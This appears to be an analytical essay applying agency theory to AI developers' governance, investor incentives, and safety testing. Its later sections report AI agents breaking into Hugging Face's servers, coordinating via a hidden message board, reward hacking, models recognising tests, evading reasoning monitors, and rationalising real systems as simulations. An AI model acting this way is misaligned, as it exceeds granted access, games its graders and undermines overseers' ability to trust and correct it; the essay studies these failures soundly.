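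In general, if a delay reduces the probability of catastrophe by Δp:

investors accept it if cost < Δp × value of the company

society accepts it if cost < Δp × (value of the company + harm to outsiders)

With these numbers, investors and society disagree about any delay that costs between $1 billion and $11 billion. If the harm to outsiders were ten times as large, society would pay up to $101 billion for the same reduction in risk, but investors would still pay only $1 billion, because they can't lose more than their shares are worth. Legal liability can make the company pay for some of the harm, but a company ruined by the catastrophe has little money left.

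The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure a change of 0.1 percentage point in the risk of a catastrophe. But investors and the public will disagree about some delays whenever outsiders stand to lose anything, and about many delays if outsiders stand to lose far more than the company is worth. Anthropic itself expects that outsiders might lose that much. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that even the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

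The business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti points out that the modern prospectus developed after the railway manias to tell investors what could go wrong for them. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) describes how the filing covers rogue agents and lost jobs as possible costs to Anthropic but leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. Even with a perfect prospectus, the investors in the example would still vote against the delay.

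### When the answer changes

Small changes to the example can bring investors and the public into agreement, sometimes against the delay.

| Version of the example | Net gain to investors | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −$4 billion | +$6 billion |
| The delay costs only $0.5 billion | +$0.5 billion | +$10.5 billion |
| The extra testing also wins $4.5 billion of profit from competitors | +$0.5 billion | +$6 billion |
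| A competitor releases a similar model anyway, so the risk falls by only 0.02 points | −$4.8 billion | −$2.8 billion |
| The delay also costs users $7 billion in benefits | −$4 billion | −$1 billion |

When a delay for extra testing would cost investors little, better information helps a great deal. Investors want the testing, and a manager who skips it to beat a competitor fails both them and the public. Many precautions are probably like this. Fixing a faulty grader before a training run might take a few days, and an investor who understood the danger would insist on it.

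Customers may also pay for safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety and careful ones succeed commercially. This makes sense for harms that fall on the customer. A bank doesn't want an agent that enters systems without permission, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of Anthropic's models got into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests. The bank has much less reason to pay to protect strangers from a rare catastrophe, because it would bear only a tiny part of the harm and its choice of supplier would barely change the odds.

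Competition can also reduce the public benefit of a delay. If only one company delays, the total risk will usually fall by less than its engineers would hope. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that caution by OpenAI or Anthropic does no good if their peers "plow ahead at breakneck speed". I think this goes too far, since a developer can still reduce the chance that a thief steals its own weights or that its own model does damage. But the risk would fall further if all the leading developers delayed together, and none of them would lose customers to the others.

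AI also has external benefits, as in the last row of the table. If a model would help researchers cure a disease, delaying it would impose a loss on patients that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. Investors can therefore be too cautious for the public as well as too reckless, though a company that can charge for the benefits and escape most of the harm will tend to be too reckless.

### Investors who own a bit of everything

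Investors would accept the original delay only if they treated at least $4,000 billion of the outsiders' losses as their own. Many large investors might do so, because they own shares in nearly every big company.

A pension fund that owns 1% of the AI developer and 1% of every other listed company would lose $50 million from the delay, its share of the lost profit. If $6,000 billion of the harm to outsiders took the form of lower values for the other companies, a catastrophe would cost the fund $10 billion on the developer and $60 billion on its other holdings. The delay reduces the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage point, which is worth $70 million to the fund, so the fund gains $20 million overall and should support the delay. It may gain more, because some of the developer's lost profit would go to competitors that the fund also owns.

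Investors who hold so much of the economy are sometimes called universal owners. Their interests are closer to the public's than a founder's are, but they aren't the same, because deaths and lost freedom affect a portfolio's value only to the extent that they affect profits. A fund with unusually large holdings in AI developers and chipmakers would also have more to lose from a delay than this one.

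The fund also needs a manager, which brings back the original agency problem. If the manager charges 0.05% of assets a year, the $20 million gain for clients adds $10,000 to the annual fee, which wouldn't pay for much investigation of a training run. Even a fund that did investigate and object could not outvote the people in control of the leading American developers.

Some investors might accept the delay because they care about other people. OpenAI partly tested this. It relied on donations at first, and when it began taking investors' money, it advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" and capped their profits at up to a hundred times their investment. It later justified moving to a more conventional structure by saying that donations and capped profits could not cover the cost of its research. Some people will clearly give up some return for a good cause, but probably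 too few to fund a frontier developer.

### What directors of a public benefit corporation owe the public

If investors won't choose the delay, the law could require directors to consider everyone else. The public benefit corporation, a form that both Anthropic and OpenAI use, was designed to let them do that. Under Delaware law, its directors must weigh investors' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ...".

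The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. In the example, the break-even weight is 40 cents for each dollar of harm to outsiders. Directors who counted that dollar in full would choose the delay, while directors who counted it as ten cents would value the extra safety at $2 billion and release the model. Either board could say that it had balanced the interests, and no court is likely to calculate the break-even weight.

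Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, so the people at risk have no right to. Delaware also requires the shareholders who sue to hold at least 2% of the shares between them or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, so the threshold would exclude most small investors but not a fund or a wealthy individual. But the shareholders in the example have no financial reason to sue, because the board's refusal to delay made them $4 billion better off.

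Even a public-spirited shareholder with enough stock would find the case hard to win. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, reports very little public litigation over directors' duties to a company's stated purpose. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a company can use the public as a pretext while pursuing profit, and that the duties and disclosures would barely constrain it.

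Delaware also requires a periodic statement on how the company has served the people it affects. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. But results are hard to report when the main one is that no disaster happened.

The public benefit corporation is more useful to directors who already want to be careful. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He says that even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to own Twitter, their duties would have required them to sell, because Musk offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Ortutay (2026) reports this example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* and notes that a public benefit corporation could have had to consider more than the price.

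Outside a sale, though, directors have a lot of freedom. The legal scholar Gad Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), argues that the directors of an ordinary corporation can already put safety first if they can plausibly say that doing so will make the company more valuable in the long run. A board could easily say this about a delay, and it might be true.

There is little evidence from experience. The listed public benefit corporations before Anthropic, which included an insurer and a company that sells glasses, were all much smaller. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly".

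### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales think companies should serve shareholders' welfare, including their concern for other people, instead of the share price alone. They reject Milton Friedman's view that a company should pursue only profit, partly because it is often cheaper to avoid a harm than to repair it. For example, not burning coal is more efficient than scrubbing the pollution out of the air. They also argue that a company can start with good intentions and gradually lose them, which they call amoral drift.

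Small shareholders may accept a takeover they dislike because each has so little influence over the outcome. Suppose a bidder who plans to cut safety testing offers a woman with 100 shares an extra $10 for each. She would give up $50,000 to stop him, but there is only one chance in a million that her shares will decide the outcome. Refusing to sell is therefore worth five cents to her, while selling earns her an extra $1,000. If most shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins, even if they all dislike his plan. Directors who want to keep control will cut the testing before he arrives. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximise the share price, so companies can drift away from what shareholders want even without a bidder.

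Founders can block this by giving the votes to themselves or to a trust. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Anthropic and OpenAI took power away from shareholders but left themselves exposed to employees and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Superstakeholders own claims on future profits, as shareholders do, and can also cripple the company by leaving. A programmer on a fixed salary has good reason to prefer a stable employer, but one paid mostly in shares gains far more from rapid growth and may accept more risk for it.

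When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, many of the company's staff threatened to leave. Staff had a lot of money at stake. Outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's stock at zero. In February 2024, after Altman's return, staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. The chapter attributes the threat to leave to these profit interests, but calls this account speculative. Staff may also have trusted Altman or thought that the board had treated him badly. Nobody has shown that they would have accepted the dismissal if they had owned no shares.

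Even so, the argument makes better information seem a less useful remedy. Engineers see more of the training than any investor does, but if owning shares leads them to want what investors want, they have the same financial reason to reject the $5 billion delay.

The chapter suggests raising money in ways that reward good behaviour. One is a bond that the company needn't repay if it meets its social goals. Another is cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, so that the existing owners lose part of the company. Both need lenders who will accept a lower return in exchange for safety, and OpenAI's experience with donations suggests there may be too few.

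Drift doesn't look inevitable in other industries. Nonprofit foundations own many companies in Denmark, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these companies usually do about as well financially as comparable firms, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on their social performance, but it is also fairly positive. Presumably, few of them have had to raise tens of billions of dollars quickly. Companies in which a guardian of the mission can overrule the investors are much rarer. Fortune (2026) counted only three that had ever tried this, including Anthropic and OpenAI. That is too few to estimate how often they fail.

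### Weiss's objections

Weiss considers whether regulators should encourage or require structures like these. He sets two conditions. The structures must make companies more careful, and they must not damage fundraising and hiring so much that society loses more than it gains. He doubts that the best-known versions meet either condition.

One of his objections is about competence. Someone with no financial interest in a company is less likely to release a dangerous model for money, but may be more likely to release one by mistake. Founders on the board often understand the product much better than the independent directors do. In Goshen and Squire's terms, replacing an insider with a trustee can reduce conflict costs while increasing competence costs.

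Weiss also criticises profit caps, which should in theory make investors less greedy. A technology company may invest to get early access to a model or to sell computing power, and a cap on its shares doesn't limit those benefits. A cap also changes the investor's attitude to risk, and Weiss thinks the change may be for the worse. Suppose an investor can receive at most $100, and a quick release would earn him exactly that. He has no reason to wait for an even chance of $50 or $300, because the cap reduces the average value of waiting from $175 to $75.

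But this depends on the careful option being the bigger gamble. Suppose instead that a quick release brings a 90% chance of $200 and a 10% chance of ruin, while waiting brings $150 for certain. An investor without a cap prefers the quick release, which is worth $180 on average. If his profit is capped at $100, the quick release is worth only $90 on average and waiting is worth $100, so he would rather wait. This case is closer to the catastrophe people worry about, so a cap could do some good among investors who mainly want a financial return.

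I find Weiss's broader advice persuasive, which is to look at who actually has power over a company, whatever its charter says. It also applies to his own criticism, since a weak formal protection may matter a great deal when the people running the company want to use it.

### When managers are more careful than investors

Agency theory usually focuses on managers who do too little for investors, but a manager might also do more for the public than investors want. Suppose the manager in the example cares about the outsiders and delays the release, telling everyone that the data centre needs repairs. The delay costs the investors $4 billion and leaves society $6 billion better off.

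To an investor, an unprofitable delay for safety is an agency cost. Jensen and Meckling count charitable donations as a manager's perk, along with office furniture, and such a delay belongs on the same list. Monitoring would reveal the delay, a board loyal to investors would forbid it, and a large shareholding would make the manager pay for part of it. These remedies would work as intended, but they would put the public in more danger by discouraging delays that improve safety.

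Managers sometimes seem more cautious than their investors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei calls for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, although he owns billions of dollars' worth of Anthropic stock. Nolan describes a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the company warned investors that other customers might delay purchases or decide not to buy. The dispute was about how customers use a model rather than whether the model is safe, but managers still accepted a commercial cost for a principle.

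The evidence that investors would accept a large cost for safety is weaker. Mowshowitz reads the IPO filing as playing down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, and notes that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. If it expected investors to reward caution, it would probably have emphasized its caution more.

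Amodei's proposal might also suit Anthropic commercially. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei wrote his essay. A leader has less to lose if everyone slows down together. Karpf doesn't want the industry to police itself. If it did, the public would be relying on the character of a few people it did not choose and can't observe.

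Whether better information for investors would make the public safer therefore depends on the company's managers. If a careless manager planned to skip the $0.5 billion delay in the table, investors who could see this would make him delay, and society would gain $10.5 billion. But they would also stop a careful manager from choosing the $5 billion delay, and society would lose $6 billion. If these are the only two possibilities, giving investors perfect information helps the public on average when the chance of a careless manager is above about 36%. An inspector who worked for the public could require the $0.5 billion delay and still allow the $5 billion one.

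## Can the developers themselves tell whether a model is safe?

Even an inspector with full access to an AI company would learn only what its developers know or could find out, which may not be enough to tell whether a frontier model is safe. The engineers who trained the model can read everything it writes during a test and still fail to predict what it will do later in a situation they never thought to test. Agency theory is mostly about facts that the agent knows and the principal doesn't, so it fits AI companies worst when the developers themselves can't tell whether a model is safe.

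### Three kinds of ignorance

In *The Economics of Agency* (1985), the economist Kenneth Arrow divided agency problems into hidden action and hidden information. Managers who secretly cut a four-week safety test to one week have taken a hidden action. If they run the full test but conceal a bad result, the investors face hidden information. Under symmetric uncertainty, the managers know no more about the danger than the investors do. They can run the full test and report the result honestly, and the model can still do something dangerous that nobody foresaw.

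Economists have good answers to both of Arrow's problems. Investors can deal with hidden action through monitoring and incentive pay, and draw out hidden information by offering a choice of contracts. For example, an insurer that can't tell careful drivers from careless ones may sell a cheap policy that leaves the driver to pay the first $2,000 of any claim, and an expensive one that covers everything. Careful drivers tend to pick the cheap one. Investors could similarly offer a developer better terms in return for a heavy penalty after any serious accident, and a developer that had kept a bad test result to itself would probably refuse.

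But a developer that mistakenly believed its model was safe would accept the offer. The offer reveals what the managers think, which is of little use if they are wrong. An auditor would find nothing concealed, and a new chief executive would know no more than the old one. Investors would gain more by paying for better tests, or for a slower release and stronger barriers around the model, which limit the damage if everyone is wrong.

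In standard economic models, a firm's profit depends partly on effort and partly on luck, such as changes in the price of oil, which neither owners nor managers can foresee. But these models usually assume that both sides know the odds and that results arrive in time for owners to reward or punish managers. Nobody knows the odds that a new AI model will cause a disaster, and a careless developer may go for years without one.

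### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that one new model in ten is unsafe, meaning that it would do serious harm in some situation its users will eventually create. The developer has a test that safe models pass 95% of the time and unsafe models 40%. Out of 1,000 models, 855 of the 900 safe ones and 40 of the 100 unsafe ones would pass. Since 40 of the 895 models that pass are unsafe, a pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to about 4.5%.

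Now suppose that unsafe models behave well when they recognise a test, and so pass 90% of the time. Then 90 of the 945 models that pass are unsafe. A pass lowers the chance that a model is unsafe only to about 9.5%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the time and money spent on testing.

The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem and is simplest in odds (a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9):

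odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of unsafe models / pass rate of safe models)

A pass provides less reassurance the closer the fraction is to 1. The fraction is 0.42 for the original test and 0.95 for the one that unsafe models recognise. A model would have to pass the weaker test 16 times to provide as much reassurance as one pass on the original. Even 16 passes would be enough only if the results were independent, and an unsafe model that recognises the test once will probably recognise it again.

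A failure also becomes weaker evidence that a model is unsafe. On the original test, 60 unsafe models and 45 safe ones fail, so a model that fails has a 57% chance of being unsafe. If unsafe models recognise the test, only 10 of them fail, while the same 45 safe ones still fail. The chance then drops to 18%, and a manager who dismissed every failure as a false alarm would be right 82% of the time.

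In every row of this table, the developer announces that its model passed, and investors assume that it ran the original test once.

| What really happened | Risk that investors infer | Risk that managers infer | Risk given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passed the original test | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Hidden action: managers shortened the test, so unsafe models pass 80% of the time | 4.5% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
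| Hidden information: the model failed, then passed a repeat, and managers reported only the pass | 4.5% | 36% | 36% |
| Symmetric uncertainty: unsafe models recognise the test and pass 90% of the time | 4.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

(The 36% assumes that the two results are independent.) An auditor who compared the company's records with its announcement could catch the shortened test and the unreported failure, but not a case where unsafe models recognised the test, because the records would look like those of an ordinary pass. The unreported failure is by far the most dangerous case in the table, so it is worth catching a company's dishonesty even where the tests are poor.

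If graders penalise bad behaviour only in settings that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well only in those settings. Volkswagen's diesel cars followed a similar pattern. Their engine software detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution, which rose again on the road. That was a hidden action, because engineers had written the software and investigators could find people who knew about it. Training can produce the same pattern in a neural network without anyone intending it.

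### OpenAI's agents, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the problem back to May, when the company was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone and many to have no internet access. On 12 May, one agent left a note for the others on an internal OpenAI service. The agents began using the service as a message board, and by 26 May one of them had reached the internet.

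An internal team saw signs of both in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the staff on call traced it to the message board but decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out the service. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, but the leaders handling the response didn't realise what the agents had been using it for. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had made a new board.

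Over the following days, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own models until 20 July.

The agents were looking for answers to a set of 898 difficult cybersecurity tasks. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted. But some had found a published description of a stricter grader, and many kept breaking into systems to satisfy it, which did not raise their scores. Even an engineer who knew the tasks and the grader perfectly would have had trouble predicting this.

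OpenAI had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, but chose not to run them on these evaluations. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. What one team saw in May also didn't reach the people who needed it in July, although nobody seems to have been hiding it. Other facts were new to everyone. The agents used software flaws that nobody had discovered before, and they cooperated on tasks they were supposed to do separately.

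OpenAI made one discovery outside these categories when it reviewed its own records. During a training run that contributed to the model, agents had cheated in complex ways more and more often, and the graders had rewarded some of this cheating. The company had held this information for weeks, but nobody had pieced it together.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the United Nations, studied the incident and found that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). The immediate lesson in the panel's own report, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The graver lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly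 break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better management would deal with the security lapses but not the training problem.

### Anthropic searches its own records

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model reads, writes and does) from cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. In the tests that went wrong, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but someone had mistakenly set up the environment with an open connection.

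The three incidents involved six test runs. An inspector who picked 1,000 of the 141,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of them. Even the full search missed a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic found it in August, in further transcripts it came across while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

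Anthropic also changed its mind about what had happened. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After more study, it concluded that this reasoning was biased and disregarded considerable evidence that the internet was real. Researchers re-ran the most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, from chosen points in the transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic had a complete record of the event but misread it at first, and it conceded that it should have been more cautious about inferring what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

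The investigation found no single cause in the model's training. Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about what was real and no permitted solution. Few real cases are likely to come closer to symmetric uncertainty. Yet Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and somebody could have checked beforehand whether they were.

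### Tests that models recognise

Researchers say a model shows "evaluation awareness" when its reasoning or behaviour suggests that it has identified a situation as a test. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in the system card, or safety report, for its November models that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most tests of alignment, which look for behaviour that departs from what people intended. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

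That worry is reasonable, but a test can still be useful when the model suspects it is being tested. A model may note that a scenario looks artificial and still act as it otherwise would. In the worked example, what weakens the test is that unsafe models pass more often, and their pass rate is hard to measure without already knowing which models are unsafe.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. They might have behaved better with real systems at stake, or the statement might have been the same convenient reasoning that Mythos 5 had produced on the real internet.

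Good scores are just as difficult to interpret. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, exceeded its permissions 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is probably a large improvement, but a model with a 1% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 attempts without a failure, and it might fail more often in settings unlike the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

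### Looking inside the network

If a model's behaviour can mislead, a developer might examine its calculations instead. The developer has every weight and can record every number the network computes. Interpretability research aims to work out what these numbers mean, which is difficult.

Anthropic's interpretability team long hoped to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts produce behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team had turned towards work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour and tracing its causes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith), a post from Google DeepMind's team, had described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier.

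Research into models' internal activity has become more urgent because their written reasoning may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers have had more success translating a network's internal activity into text than explaining the network completely. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such translation tools, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

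An imperfect tool could still be very useful. If an internal monitor caught half of the 90 unsafe models that detect the test and pass it, and rejected no safe ones, the chance that an approved model is unsafe would fall from 9.5% to 5%.

### The developer as a principal

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies agency theory to AI systems themselves. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail website in a few months, starting with $100,000. The user leaves most of the limits unstated, such as whether the agent may hand work to other agents and how often it should report back. Shareholders leave similar gaps when they hire a manager. A developer that uses AI agents to write code and run experiments is, like this user, a principal to its models, while also being an agent to its investors.

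AI systems are taking on more of this research. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In September, the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI board committee that reviews safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he cites the company's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own estimate is several months to several years.

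Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Reinforcement learning is a kind of incentive scheme, and OpenAI's agents got into another company's servers while trying to raise their score. Monitoring is also hard to scale. If AI agents doing research made 10,000 changes a day and a company had 20 people who could each check 50, they would check 10% of the changes. Hiring 20 more people would raise this to 20%, but only if the agents were still working at the same speed.

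Developers use AI to check AI, and the checker may have the same weakness as the system it checks. Anthropic found that a new set of monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitors also accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated.

An AI agent is easier to supervise than a person in one respect. A developer can keep a complete record of what the agent did and re-run it from any point with one fact changed, as Anthropic's researchers did. No employer can do that with an engineer. Someone still has to search and interpret the records, but few of the agent's actions have to stay hidden permanently.

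### Drugs, banks and car repairs

Like AI developers, drug companies don't know at first whether a new medicine is safe, so they run trials to find out. A drug acts on a patient's liver the same way inside a trial as outside it, but a model that recognises tests may behave differently during them.

Outsiders have trouble judging banks, too. In *Rating Banks*, Donald Morgan (2002) compared the ratings that the agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave to the same bonds. The two should usually agree if a company is easy to assess, but they disagreed more often about banks and insurers than about other companies. Morgan traced the uncertainty about banks to assets whose risks are hard to observe or easy to change, especially loans and trading positions.

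Split ratings measure outsiders' uncertainty, and bankers may know a great deal more. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether they did before the 2008 financial crisis by looking at the homes that finance managers who worked with mortgage-backed securities bought and sold for themselves. If these managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold their houses or put off buying. On average, they did neither, which suggests that many of them believed in what they were selling, and that insiders can misjudge their own products even when those products are not neural networks.

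In a 1973 paper on fraud, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. For example, a driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair still doesn't know whether the car needed it.

Safety against rare disasters is hard to judge even after years of use. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and an unsafe model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. A year without a catastrophe lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to 9.9%, and ten such years lower it to 9.1%. An investor could therefore hold the shares for a decade without learning whether the developer had been careful or lucky. Unlike a mechanic, who usually knows whether a car needed a repair, the developer may know no more than its customers about whether its model is safe.

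### What developers do know

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, see the Hugging Face incident as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight, not a puzzle about AI. They argue that OpenAI's agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and rules that nobody enforced, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, talk of a model escaping control shifts the blame from the company to the machine.

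Developers can know many facts relevant to a model's safety without understanding its neural network. OpenAI could have known which evaluations its monitors covered and counted the tasks that no model had ever solved. A developer also knows which tests it ran, how much it spent on them, who set the release date and how many alerts staff closed without action. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it normally puts around its models can make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during these tests. It could measure this effect without knowing why the models behaved as they did.

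The objection goes too far if it means good engineering would remove the uncertainty. Anthropic had the model, the transcripts and the training records, and still couldn't find a single cause for what Mythos 5 did. Secure test environments protect outsiders from a model that nobody fully understands, but the developer still won't know what the model will do once customers connect it to their own systems.

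Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish between failing to understand a system and building it faster than anyone can check it. The state of the science limits how much a developer can understand, but the developer chooses how long to spend checking. OpenAI could have reviewed the May training records before it restarted its tests in July. The review would have taken time and computing power, but it might have prevented the break-in.

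Managers may even prefer not to know whether a model is safe. Suppose an executive owns shares worth $50 million, which would lose $30 million of their value if his model failed a safety test. Investors already assume that it will pass, so a pass would not raise the share price. The original test in the example fails 10.5% of models, so running it would cost him $3.15 million on average. If he skips it, he knows no more about the model's safety than investors do, but only he knows that he chose not to test it. An outsider with access to the test budget and calendar might find that out.

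## Can disclosure and outside evaluators let investors see inside?

Investors can learn which dangers a developer worries about, but very little about how carefully its staff deal with them. Companies mostly publish warnings, promises and test results. An outside evaluator with an employee's access can check what the staff actually did, and a few evaluators began doing this in 2026. But the developers choose the evaluators and can withhold much of the evidence, and there is no agreement yet on what a model must do to count as safe.

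One of the two developers described earlier spends a month checking its graders before a reinforcement learning run, and the other spends an afternoon. An investor who wants to know which is which would probably start by reading what the companies publish.

### What investors receive

The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to about 69,800 words, or 30% of the filing, according to Chakravorti, who takes the figure from Axios. Axios put Meta's risk factors at about 15,600 words. Some of Anthropic's warnings are frank. Nolan reports that the company says it could lose visibility into its own operations as Claude writes more of its code and does more of its research, and that it may become less able to measure how aligned its models are.

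But a careless developer could print the same warnings. As with a passed test, evidence that is equally likely to come from a careful company or a careless one doesn't change the odds that the company is careful. Companies also have a legal reason to warn about as many dangers as they can, since shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger that the company disclosed. No official vouches for the contents either, and the cover of Anthropic's S-1 states that no regulator has judged the filing's "accuracy or adequacy".

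Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He intends it for the public, but investors would learn more from it than from another 10,000 words of warnings, because a careless developer could not answer truthfully without looking bad.

System cards are more specific, but they mostly describe a finished model. The nonprofit METR contributed a summary to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) based it mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests during 10 business days of access. Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off. For the earlier Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not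 put an upper limit on the model's abilities. Either summary could read the same however long staff had spent checking the graders.

In a risk report, a developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. Anthropic's February 2026 report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence in the report did not establish it. Part of the argument relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR could draw on its own tests and other evidence, but an investor who had only the report would have been right to doubt the conclusion.

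The next report, in August, had public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was consistent with all this, but "roughly two" would have been more informative to investors.

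Large investors in private companies usually get information that the public doesn't. The model contract published by the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade body, gives major investors regular accounts, a budget and the right to question the company's officers. But the company can withhold trade secrets, and the investors' rights under the contract normally end when it goes public. After that, US rules generally stop the company from telling favoured investors anything important before it tells everyone else, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. Large investors may therefore get less information after an IPO, even though small investors get more.

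| Source of information | What it might reveal about the grader check |
|---|---|
| Prospectus | that training can produce a model that misbehaves |
| System card | whether the finished model cheated in the tests that staff ran |
| Risk report | whatever the company included in its argument |
| Safety framework | perhaps a promise to check, but not whether staff kept it |
| Private investor's rights | perhaps the budget for testing, if the accounts show it separately |

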